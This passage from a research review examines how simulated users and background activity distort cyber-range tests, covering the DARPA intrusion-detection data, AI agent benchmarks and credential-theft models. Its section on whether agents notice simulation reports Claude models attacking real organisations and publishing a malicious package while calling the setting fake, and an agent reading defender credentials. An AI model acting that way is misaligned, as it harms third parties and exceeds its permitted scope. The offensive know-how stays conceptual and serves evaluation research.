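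The simulated users came from the Human plugin for Caldera, a tool from the US research organisation MITRE that automates attacks for security exercises. The plugin performs everyday actions to make the attacks harder to pick out. Lamp and colleagues ran it on 14 virtual machines running Ubuntu Server, a version of Linux. They removed tasks that need Windows, such as opening Paint, but otherwise kept the default settings, under which each user opens a terminal, runs simple commands and browses the web at random intervals.

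For each day, the classifiers estimated the probability that a person was using each simulated user's machine. A score under 0.5 counts as non-human. The average score was 0.24 with the summer classifier and 0.31 with the autumn one, with the spring classifier in between.

To find out why, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a score. At 3:31 in the afternoon, for example, the simulated users were making few connections and exchanging few packets, which lowered their score. Lamp and colleagues then changed the plugin so that each user stopped for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for a meeting or a break. Scores rose with all three classifiers. The paper plots the gain in a bar chart but does not state its size.

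This remedy is slightly odd because an hour of idleness would normally reduce traffic further. Lamp and colleagues think the new pattern of timing, direction and volume mattered more than the breaks. They also evaluated the change with the same classifiers they had used to identify it. A tougher test would train a new classifier to distinguish the modified simulated users from real people.

The classifiers may have given the plugin low scores partly because it ran on Linux servers. The people in the training data used desktops and laptops, while the non-human group included virtual machines and server clusters. Two comparisons would help to test this, but Lamp and colleagues report neither. One is a person working on one of the 14 servers for a day, and the other is a server with the plugin switched off. If the person also scored 0.3, the plugin's score would be little evidence that its activity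 looked unrealistic.

Some of the patterns the classifiers learned had little to do with users. They gave weight to the hours after midnight, probably because computers install updates then. One of the three most influential inputs was the number of bytes the monitor had failed to capture. A perfect imitation of the sales clerk could score lower on an isolated range simply because the workstation had no updates to download.

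A high score would not prove much either. The classifiers learned to tell laptops from thermostats and printers, and their training data included no simulated users. A score of 0.9 would mean that a simulated user looked more like a person's computer than like a device, which is a lower standard than being indistinguishable from a person. The training data also came from people at a university. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that traffic patterns can differ greatly between networks, so a classifier trained on a campus might well reject traffic from a real twelve-person firm.

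### The DARPA evaluation

The best-known case of unrealistic activity spoiling a test dates from 1998 and 1999, when MIT Lincoln Laboratory, later the home of LARIAT, evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Intrusion detectors are programs that monitor a network or a machine and raise an alert when they detect signs of an attack. The laboratory needed everyday traffic to measure how many false alerts each detector would raise.

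Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they simulated network traffic because recordings from a working network would have exposed private information. To remove it, they would have had to check every email and file transfer and change every name and address. So they built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet.

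Custom programs simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries, managers and other staff, and a few real machines responded at thousands of addresses. A statistical profile for each type of user set how often it used each Unix command, when it logged in and how long it stayed. Programmers mostly edited and compiled code, while secretaries wrote documents and sent mail. Some of the mail came from public mailing lists. The laboratory generated the rest so that words and pairs of words appeared about as often as in a sample of roughly 10,000 real messages. People did the jobs too complex to automate, such as upgrading software and adding accounts.

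In 1998, six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of data with labelled attacks, then looked for attacks in two further weeks of unlabelled data. At ten false alerts a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the attacks they had seen in training, depending on the category, but they missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic would cause as many false alerts as real traffic. The laboratory had matched features such as word frequencies and the use of Unix commands, which might not affect whether a detector raises an alert. McHugh also found surprisingly little traffic. On four days of training data, the network carried between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. McHugh saw no sign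 that the laboratory had included the malformed and peculiar packets that appear on any real network. Because most of the attacks hit a handful of machines, a group could have improved its score by ignoring all the others.

McHugh did not claim that these faults had changed the results. Artificial environments are common in experiments, and McHugh asked only that experimenters show that theirs did not affect the outcome. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not run a pilot study to check.

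Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the artificial traffic could greatly change the results. They wrote a detector that was meant to be too simple to work. During training, it records the values of a single byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection. Afterwards, it raises an alert at any new value.

The best version, which used the third of the four numbers in the sender's IP address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alerts. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

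The trick worked because the simulated internet was small. In the attack-free training data, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base. A real university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded for comparison had 24,924 such addresses, and 45% of them appeared only once. An attacker with a new address therefore stood out immediately on the simulated network, but new addresses are routine on a real public web server.

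Another giveaway was the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. The laboratory had generated attacks and normal activity on different physical machines, and many hostile packets arrived with a value one lower than the rest. The simulated traffic was also much tidier than real traffic. Its web browsers sent five different identification strings, compared with 807 on the real server, where some requests contained misspelled or garbled fields.

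Mahoney and Chan then mixed traffic from the real server into both the training and the test data. The version that had caught 79 attacks now caught none. They repeated the comparison with five serious detectors, four of them their own, and judged whether each detection had a legitimate basis. For example, a forged sender address is a legitimate clue to an attack that depends on forging addresses, but not to an attack on a public web server.

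| Detector | Caught, simulated traffic only | With a legitimate basis | Caught, real traffic mixed in | With a legitimate basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE (one mode) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

All five detectors caught far fewer attacks, but a larger share of the remaining detections made sense. The exact figures depend on traffic from one university server. That traffic was about three years newer than the simulation and contained some real attacks. Mahoney and Chan also admit that their criteria were somewhat subjective. Even so, a one-byte detector probably could not have competed with the official entrants unless the simulation made attacks easier for it to detect.

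Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) reported in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that the data was still widely used ten years later. They also found another peculiarity in it, extreme variation over time.

A modern range could repeat the time-to-live mistake if its attacks and its simulated users run on different kinds of machines. Thales used the Droids scheduler for both, which removes one such difference.

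### An artefact that hurts the detector

The faults in the DARPA data made detectors look better than they were, while the browsers' repeated failed address lookups in the Thales experiment of October 2026 made them look worse.

Hürten and colleagues generated four datasets on the same simulated network. The baseline covered three hours, with short pauses between actions so that attacks made up 9% of the flows. Another had more realistic pauses, which reduced attacks to 1.5% of flows. The other two were a five-hour version of the baseline and the dataset full of failed lookups. The researchers trained a neural network on the baseline to label each flow as normal or as one of four attack stages.

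The F1 score combines the precision of a detector's alerts, *P*, and its recall of the attacks, *R*, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect detector scores 1. The baseline detector scored 0.88 on held-back flows from its own dataset, 0.82 on the dataset with realistic pauses and 0.83 on the longer dataset, but 0.27 on the dataset full of failed lookups.

A detector trained on that dataset scored at least 0.74 on it, so the attacks there were still recognisable. The baseline detector was trained on a network where 20% of flows used UDP, but the failed lookups had raised that share to 90%. We cannot tell from the baseline detector's score alone how it failed. In a simple test with one kind of attack, a detector would score 0.27 if it caught every attack but 84% of its alerts were false, or if it raised no false alerts but missed 84% of the attacks.

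The experiment shows how much a result can depend on one accidental feature of the background activity. Because all four datasets were simulated, it cannot establish how well the detector would perform on a working network.

### Whether AI agents notice, and what they do about it

An AI agent can judge a range by reading the mail, looking at the running programs and considering whether the simulated users are believable, though unlike a classifier it has not studied months of labelled traffic from the network. If it decides that none of the activity is real, it may behave differently, and its score would then reflect that decision as well as its skill.

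Some of the best evidence comes from tests with the opposite problem, in which agents were told the setting was simulated when it was partly real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during capture-the-flag tests whose instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's first report, in July, identified its partner Irregular as the company whose test environment was involved.

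In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation. At one point it noted that the repository's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

To test whether the evidence had been too weak, the researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its steps. It had treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. So the model could recognise a real system from a single output, but had stopped drawing that conclusion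 during a long task.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

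An internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. This was lucky. In reruns from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, and it never did so when the researchers had replaced the company's name with an invented one, which is the kind of name range builders nearly always use.

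Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, in which the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had called the setting fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it concluded that the machines were real and the people were bots or actors.

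That last figure matters to anyone building simulated users. Anthropic suggests that some of the models' suspicions may have been justified, because the messages from the supposed people were written by a language model and could sound like it. If their mail is bad enough, simulated employees could therefore make a range look less real to an agent than an empty office would.

It is less certain that believing the setting was fake caused the behaviour. Calling the setting fake can help a model justify finishing its task, and Anthropic found signs of such biased reasoning in the original incidents. A model's written reasoning may also differ from its internal conclusions. In the simulations, the models that called the setting fake were correct.

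The model's behavior also depended on factors other than its belief in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, a registration record showing a long-established business reduced how often the model acted against the site only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

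None of these experiments compared a quiet range with a busy one, so they cannot show how much simulated activity would change an agent's score. They do suggest that an agent might hold back on a busy range because it takes the simulated employees for real people, and so lose points without being any less skilled. An evaluator who only wants to measure skill can reduce this risk by telling the agent, in the same words on both ranges, which machines and people it may attack. But that instruction would defeat the purpose of a test meant to show whether an agent would hold back from harming real people.

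## Reconnaissance among idle machines, live traffic and irrelevant files

An agent will learn different things on a busy range than on a quiet one, even if it does not consider whether the employees are real. Everyday activity can help reconnaissance by showing which machines people use. It can also hinder reconnaissance, because people fill a network with machines, accounts and files that have nothing to do with the attack. Researchers have measured some of the ways this activity hinders an attacker, but very little of how it helps.

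### What a workstation gives away

An attacker who reaches the sales clerk's workstation at 11:00 on a working day can learn about the network without contacting another machine. The operating system's table of current network connections shows links to the file server and the mail server. A cache of recent name lookups contains the names of both, and perhaps the name of an ordering system that the clerk opened earlier. The inbox shows that Dana looks after the servers.

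On a quiet range, the table shows little beyond the workstation's routine contact with the directory service. The name cache is nearly empty because its entries expire. Nobody has written to the clerk, either, so the attacker has to scan the network by sending packets to many addresses and noting which machines and services reply.

Active discovery scans for services, while passive discovery watches existing traffic. *Understanding passive and active service discovery* (Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos, 2007) compared the two at the University of Southern California. One active scan found 98% of services in two hours. Passive monitoring misses services that nobody is using, but outsiders were also scanning the university, and the replies to their scans sped up passive discovery by the equivalent of 9 to 15 days of extra listening. An isolated range has no such outside scans unless its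 builder simulates them.

An attacker on one workstation can capture much less traffic than a monitor for the whole network. Rapid7's *Staying Stealthy* (2013) explains that a passive tool can identify hosts from broadcasts, which go to every machine on the same part of the network. Most other traffic between colleagues never reaches the clerk's workstation. Tenable's passive monitor requires a special switch port or a network tap that captures both directions of traffic. Even then, details such as a machine's operating system may appear late or not at all, depending on the traffic. For most attackers, the workstation's own records and the clerk's mail are therefore better sources than eavesdropping.

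These records are useful only if the simulated activity reflects the working relationships in the office. If a generator paired machines at random, the connection tables would fill up but would not show that everyone depends on the file server.

A clue could shorten the attacker's search considerably even if it is often wrong. Suppose one of 50 machines matters and the attacker examines them in random order, which takes 25.5 machines on average. If the connection table lists three machines, with a 60% chance that the right one is among them, the attacker can try those first. The search then takes two machines on average if the right one is listed and 27 if it isn't, for an overall average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 27 = 12. The clue more than halves the search although it is wrong 40% of the time. An idle network of seven machines would take only four on average, so a busy network can be easier to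 search than an idle one of the same size but still harder than a small idle one.

The machines people use are not necessarily the ones an attacker can break into. Dana may keep the file server up to date because it is valuable. The best way in might be a test server that nobody has touched for years. It would be missing from the clerk's connection table, but a scan would find it.

On a small, undefended range, losing the passive clues probably hinders an agent very little, because a scan of 20 machines is quick and nobody reacts to it. The clues would be more useful on a large network, or where defenders watch for scans.

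### Finding one useful file

Suppose one file in a shared folder contains a password, and the agent reads the files in random order until it finds the password. With *N* files, it reads (*N* + 1)/2 on average. If each file takes 1,000 tokens to read, a folder of 20 files takes an average of 10.5 reads, or about 10,000 tokens. A folder of 2,000 files takes about 1,000 reads, or 1 million tokens.

A million tokens is only 1% of the 100 million that AISI allowed in one run. A limit on steps would matter more. An agent with 300 steps that opened one file per step could read 15% of the larger folder, so it would usually run out of steps before finding the password.

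A sensible agent would search by keyword instead. Ordinary software then reads the files, and the agent uses tokens only on the list of matches and the files it opens. In the table below, the search always finds the useful file, each match takes 50 tokens to list, and the agent opens the matches in random order. The two search rows differ in how many irrelevant files also contain the keyword.

| Method | Tokens, 20 files | Tokens, 2,000 files |
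|---|---|---|
| Reading in random order | 10,500 | 1,000,500 |
| Keyword also in 10% of irrelevant files | 2,100 | 111,000 |
| Keyword also in 1% of irrelevant files | 1,200 | 12,000 |

With the better keyword, the gap between the two folders shrinks from 990,000 tokens to about 11,000.

A keyword that misses the useful file wastes far more tokens than one that matches too many others. Dana's message about Handover/notes.txt mentions a "login", so a search of the mail for "password" would miss it. Suppose the better keyword misses the useful file one time in five, and the agent then reads everything else in random order. With 2,000 files, average use rises from 12,000 tokens to 212,000, nearly all of it from the failed searches. A capable agent would try a second keyword before reading everything. Clutter therefore separates agents that search well from those that search badly, and may hardly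 slow the best ones. The investigating agents in LEGION, which had good search tools, also lost little precision when the researchers tripled the noise.

These sums count each file once, but an agent's notes and earlier results also take up space in its context, the text the model can use at each step. When the context fills, many agents compress it. In the experiments for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compression discarded credentials and reconnaissance results, so the agent scanned hosts it had already listed. An agent on a cluttered range would probably fill its context sooner and repeat more of its work.

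A thorough search can also turn up files that belong to the range rather than to the simulated company. In one of those experiments, the attacker and defender ran on the same machine, and the attacking agent read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and every managed machine.

### Seven machines or fifty

RangeBench, a benchmark published in August 2026, provides the best measurement of how extra machines affect an AI attacker. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe building it by combining publicly known vulnerabilities into attack chains. Each chain passes through three machines in successive parts of a network, and the attacker must control one machine to reach the next.

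The researchers placed each of 287 chains in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible nodes. The instructions stayed the same, and only the background assets changed. They kept a chain only if an agent with step-by-step guidance completed it in all four networks, so the extra machines never blocked the route.

Four models then attempted every chain in every network without that guidance. Each run had a limit of 300 turns and one hour. The table gives the results for the strongest and weakest models, with medians for tool calls and time.

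| Model | Measure | 7 nodes | 12 nodes | 31 nodes | 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Success | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| | Tool calls | 104 | 125 | 151 | 177 |
| | Minutes | 33.2 | 40.1 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Success | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |
| | Tool calls | 70 | 80 | 94 | 106 |
| | Minutes | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 35.0 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the four models' success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while tool calls rose by 51% to 74% and time by 71% to 84%. The proportional losses in success differed more, with Kimi K3 losing about a sixth of its successes and GPT-5.6 Luna losing a third.

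The agents did not examine every extra machine in depth. With 43 more nodes, Kimi K3's median number of tool calls rose by 73, or 1.7 per added node, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 36, or 0.8 per added node.

Part of the fall in success may come from the one-hour time limit. In the largest network, the median run took 60 minutes with GLM-5.2 and 63.7 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These times include some delays that did not count towards the limit, so a median could exceed an hour. Many of these runs must have ended at or near the limit, and some might have succeeded with more time. The limit explains GPT-5.6 Luna's results less well, since its success fell almost as far with a median of only 35 minutes. That model tended to stop early, and may have done so more often in larger networks.

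Chance could also explain the fall in success, because each model attempted each chain only once in each network. Jiang and colleagues calculate a margin of 16 points either way for the difference between the smallest and largest networks, so the interval for every model includes zero. But that margin is very wide because their method assumes nothing about how much the results vary. If a chain's outcomes in the two networks were unrelated, the usual approximation would give a margin of 7 or 8 points, and the falls would exceed it. Success also fell at every step for all four models. The fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

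Any fall is a little surprising, because these agents had little left to discover. Their instructions named the target services, matched each target to its vulnerability, and supplied the network layout and any credentials they needed. An agent that followed them could have ignored the background assets. The researchers did not report how size affected agents with less information, which would have had to find the targets themselves.

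RangeBench also had no simulated employees using the background services, so the agents had no connection tables or mail to point them towards the right machines. The drop of about 10 points measures how much idle background services hurt the performance of well-informed agents in Linux containers. Simulated users could have made the drop larger by adding files and accounts, or smaller by revealing which machines mattered.

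*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It mixed vulnerable machines with fully updated ones, and the paper concluded that the harmless machines severely impaired the agents' reconnaissance. Its example is a vulnerability that several models could exploit in isolation but none could exploit in a larger network. By the benchmark's definitions, however, every machine in that network was vulnerable, so the example shows that agents can struggle with several targets at once, not that harmless machines distracted them.

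### Searching one machine at a time

The number of machines matters much less if an agent can examine many at once. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that had ten minutes to find the open ports (numbered addresses at which services accept connections) on networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 hosts. One kind chose a single host for each scan, and the other planned scans of whole batches of hosts.

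With a strong model, the agent that scanned single hosts found 100% of the ports on 10 hosts, 52% on 100 and 5% on 1,000. The agent that scanned in batches found every port at every network size. The single-host agent fell behind because each scan took about 11 seconds, so it had time for only 56 scans on the largest network. The researchers assumed the strong model's speed and reliability instead of measuring them, so the exact percentages mean little.

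One machine that is difficult to scan can hinder reconnaissance more than many ordinary ones. The simulated networks included decoys that advertised 780 open ports and stalled any closer inspection for up to five minutes. On networks of 100 hosts, a decoy caught the strong model's batch scans in all 20 runs, though the agent still found every port. For a small model, one decoy's long port list increased the prompt from 2,248 tokens to 4,812, which exceeded the model's limit of 4,096, and its proposals became less useful. A builder who adds 40 background assets should therefore record the type of each asset as well as the total number.

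### What a hint is worth

Researchers can also measure how difficult reconnaissance is by giving agents some of the information they would otherwise have to find. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this on eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, 113 of which were decoys or supporting machines outside the attack chain. At the lowest hint level, agents received only the addresses of the entry points. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest also listed known vulnerabilities and other weaknesses.

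GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks at the lowest level, 32.5% with the map and 46.3% with the weaknesses. The averages for all six models were about 15%, 14% and 23%. The map made little difference. It showed which parts of the network connected to each other but not which machines were worth attention.

RangeBench has a similar pattern. Kimi K3 succeeded in 15.4% of runs when it had only the entry address and the objective, 20.1% with a map and 55.7% with the full information. The last gain, 35.6 points, is more than three times the 10.6 points that Kimi K3 lost between 7 nodes and 50. Not all of this gain can be attributed to reconnaissance, though, because the most detailed hints in both benchmarks also helped with the break-in itself. An agent that knows the name of a vulnerability may remember how it works.

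AgentCyberRange separates the two more clearly in its tests on 15 web applications. Hints listing the vulnerable pages raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 32.1%. Adding the type of each vulnerability raised it only to 33.0%. The agent's main difficulty was finding the right page. It detected 35% of vulnerabilities two interactions from the front page, but 11% of those six away.

Inside the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, even though their instructions warned them not to spend equal effort on hardened or decoy entry points. Liu, Dai and colleagues did not vary the number of decoys, so their results cannot show how much better the agents would have done without decoys.

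On one range, the intended route led through a company wiki that held credentials for the next system. Agents took over the wiki's server but did not search the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. An agent designed for security testing failed in the same way. Adding informative mail and documents to a range would help only agents that read them, so two models that score equally on a quiet range could score differently once this content is added.

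### On a live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten security professionals and several AI agents access to a university's real computer science network rather than a cyber range. The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. One participant found a directory that revealed 27,000 users to anyone who queried it.

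Lin and colleagues also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts sub-agents to follow up leads. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models. The table shows how many weaknesses each participant reported.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Duplicate or not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
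| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The professionals' valid reports covered 49 different weaknesses. ARTEMIS with a mixture of models came second, behind one professional, in a ranking by severity and technical difficulty. Two other agents refused the task, and a third stalled during early reconnaissance.

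About a third of the agents' reports were duplicates or invalid, compared with 3% of the professionals'. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent the agent back to the login page. Ranges that award points for finding a hidden string or a planted file do not usually penalise such mistakes. In a real attack, every false lead uses up some of the budget, and a large network has more of them.

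ARTEMIS handled the size of the network well in one respect. It started a sub-agent as soon as a scan turned up something interesting, and had up to eight working at once. One professional, by contrast, noted a promising directory server but never went back to it.

Searching files was harder. A professional found a password in a publicly readable shared folder, and the researchers gave this finding the highest detection difficulty rating in their published list of reports. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 reported 14 readable shared folders on one machine but no password in any of them. These may have been different folders, but the agent's report did not describe a search of the files inside.

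The scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, also mattered more here than in small tests. On capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 49% with ARTEMIS and 46% with CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Part of the difference is that CyAgent stopped within two hours, while the researchers counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. But a small, quiet test does not require an agent to keep a long search going.

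The study had no quiet copy of the university's network for comparison, so it cannot show how a busy network affects an attacker. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network contained, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the number of findings. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The ten professionals worked for different lengths of time, and one had done a lot of reconnaissance before the recorded session. The study ran each ARTEMIS version once, using models from 2025.

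The rules also prohibited phishing and other deception, so the thousands of people on the network could not become targets. Most of the weaknesses that ARTEMIS found, such as default passwords, open folders and outdated software, would have existed even if nobody had been using the network. But some professionals tried to intercept login attempts crossing the network, which works only when a person or program is logging in.

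## Credential theft and lateral movement depend on who has logged in

A quiet range rules out some kinds of credential theft, such as intercepting logins, because they need users to be active. Other kinds, such as finding a password in a shared folder, are almost unchanged.

### What each kind of theft needs from users

| What the attacker exploits | What it needs from users | What a builder can plant instead |
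|---|---|---|
| Secrets left in a machine's memory | A recent login by someone with useful rights | A session opened by a script or service |
| A machine asking for a name it cannot find | A typing mistake, or software with outdated settings | A script that keeps asking for a wrong name |
| A person's trust | Someone who opens a file or answers a message | A rule, or a hired player, that opens what arrives |
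| A stored or guessable password | Nothing, once the password exists | The password itself |

Windows networks typically combine two login methods, Kerberos and NTLM, which leave different secrets on a machine. *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) describes how long each lasts. Kerberos tickets stay on a machine only while their owner is logged in, and by default the machine can renew them for up to a week. NTLM relies on the password hash, which often stays until the machine restarts, even if the owner has logged out. The hash works until the owner changes the password.

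Dana's visit to fix the printer might therefore leave usable credentials on the workstation for ten minutes or several weeks, depending on the login method and how often the clerk restarts the machine. Newer versions of Windows can isolate these credentials, making them much harder to steal.

An attacker can also steal credentials when a Windows machine looks up a name that isn't in the network's address book. The machine may then query all the machines around it for the name. If the attacker's machine responds, the first machine may try to log in to it, and the attacker can capture the login attempt. MITRE's *Adversary-in-the-Middle*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends disabling the protocols used for these queries where they aren't needed.

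People cause some of these requests by mistyping an address. NCC Group's *local network compromise despite good patching* attributes others to software that looks for machines that no longer exist, and to automatic queries for the name "wpad", which browsers use to find a web proxy. It describes typical Windows networks as "awash" with such broadcasts. Many would continue in an empty office. A newly built range has few of them because it has no users and its software has had no time to fall out of date.

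Deceiving a person needs someone to deceive, and AISI had left users out of its ranges as a way to extend access.

An attacker can get some passwords without any user activity. Some are stored in scripts and shared folders, and others are simple enough to guess. Under some directory settings, an attacker can also request data encrypted with a key derived from an account's password, then guess the password without contacting the network again. The password must be weak, but the account's owner does not have to be logged in.

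A quiet range without substitutes mostly tests this last kind of theft. Its maintenance software may also open a few sessions, and an agent can steal credentials from them even though the builder never meant them to be part of the attack.

### How often a machine holds an administrator's credentials

Suppose an administrator logs in to each machine at an average rate of *r* times per working day, and each login leaves a secret that lasts *D* working days on average. A machine then holds an average of *rD* live secrets. If logins follow a Poisson process, like the network sessions in the twelve-person office, the chance that a machine holds at least one secret is

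1 − exp(−*rD*).

The Last Ones has about 20 machines. If Dana logs in to each of 20 machines once every ten working days, *r* is 0.1. If secrets last two days, *rD* is 0.2 and each machine has an 18% chance of holding a secret. The chance that at least one of the 20 holds a secret is 1 − exp(−20 × 0.2), or 98%.

An attacker with a single foothold starts with only the 18% chance. The 98% matters to an attacker who can already reach the other machines by another route, such as a software flaw, and read their memory.

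How long the secrets last matters as much as how often Dana logs in. If every visit lasts ten minutes and leaves nothing behind, *D* is 10/480 of an eight-hour day. With the same number of visits, the chance falls to 0.2% for one machine and 4% for the network. A builder who simulates the logins correctly but makes every user log out cleanly, or restarts the machines each night, could remove most of the attacker's opportunities to steal credentials without noticing.

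The users make little difference during a short test. Dana logs in twice a day across the 20 machines, so a two-hour run includes 0.5 new logins on average. The chance of at least one is 39%, and the chance of one on the attacker's foothold is 2.5%. A fast agent may finish before anyone logs in anywhere useful. An attacker on one workstation would wait an average of ten working days for Dana's next login. A criminal might wait that long, but few evaluators would fund a test of that length.

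Most of what an agent can steal in two hours must therefore be on the machines when it arrives. If every run starts from newly built machines that nobody has logged in to, the simulated users have to work for a while before the agent arrives. The table assumes that every secret lasts two days on average and is equally likely to disappear at any moment.

| Time the simulated office has run before the attack | Chance that at least one of 20 machines holds a secret |
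|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One working day | 79% |
| Five working days | 97% |
| Indefinitely | 98% |

A snapshot of only the disks doesn't save the contents of memory, so a range restored from one starts each attempt quiet, no matter how busy it was before.

The formula treats every machine alike, but administrators log in to some machines far more often than others. Suppose Dana logs in only to two servers, once a day each. The total number of logins is unchanged, so the chance that some machine holds a secret is still 98%. But the chance for a machine picked at random falls from 18% to about 9%, because 18 of the 20 never hold one. An attacker who starts on the sales clerk's workstation has no chance of finding a secret there.

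An attacker can also change the rate. If the printer breaks, Dana may come sooner, unless the simulated Dana follows a fixed timeline.

### Whether one theft leads to the next

An attacker who steals one credential may be able to log in to machines that hold others. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) models this process as a contagion, using data on which systems the administrators' accounts can access. A much simpler version of the model shows how strongly the spread can depend on users.

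Suppose each stolen credential opens *k* new machines, and each of those holds another useful credential with probability *p*. One credential then leads to *pk* more on average, and the *n*th round of theft yields an expected (*pk*)^*n* new credentials. That number shrinks each round if *pk* is below 1, but grows if *pk* is above 1, which is the only case where spread tends to continue.

With *k* = 5, the 18% from the example above gives *pk* = 0.9. Raising *p* to 30% gives 1.5.

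| | *p* = 0.18 | *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| New credentials per stolen credential | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the first five machines hold none | 37% | 17% |
| Expected new credentials in the fifth round | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Chance that spread never stops on an unlimited network | 0% | 68% |

Only a modest change in behaviour separates the two columns. If the secrets still last two days, Dana would have to visit each machine about every five and a half working days instead of every ten, and a builder might choose either number without much thought.

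Even when *pk* is 0.9, an attacker collects 10 credentials on average, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and those ten would open 50 machines. Most attacks stop well short of that, but a few long chains raise the average. On a quiet range with no planted credentials, *p* is zero and the attacker gets only the first five machines.

The model assumes that:

- every credential opens the same number of machines, none of which the attacker already controls
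- machines hold credentials independently of one another
- nothing expires while the attacker works, and nobody intervenes
- the network never runs out of machines.

The last assumption fails quickly on a small range. Four credentials that each open five different machines would cover a network of 20, which is too small for slow and fast growth to differ. One domain administrator's credential would open all 20 at once. On ranges of this size, the outcome depends on whether the attacker finds any useful credential. The threshold becomes important on networks of hundreds or thousands of machines, which few ranges imitate.

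### Logins in real organisations

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied how an attacker could spread through the network of one large, unnamed organisation. In what the paper calls an identity snowball attack, the attacker takes over a machine, uses the identities of the people logged in to it to take over other machines, and repeats the process on those machines.

The researchers collected 8.5 days of login records from March 2007, covering 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They used these records to build a graph with an arrow from each machine to every account that had logged in to it. Other arrows led from accounts to the security groups they belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they could administer. If a path of arrows led from one machine to another, an attacker who controlled the first could take over the second.

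Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login. They calculated that an attacker starting from any of 981 of these machines could have reached more than 1,000 others, but they did not carry out any attacks.

In this graph, the only arrows that leave a machine are logins, which make up 130,796 of about 4.5 million arrows, or 3%. Without them, no path would continue past a machine, even with every account, group and administrative right still in place. A quiet copy of the organisation's network would therefore have had no snowball attacks, and an evaluator who tested an agent on it might have concluded that the permissions were safe.

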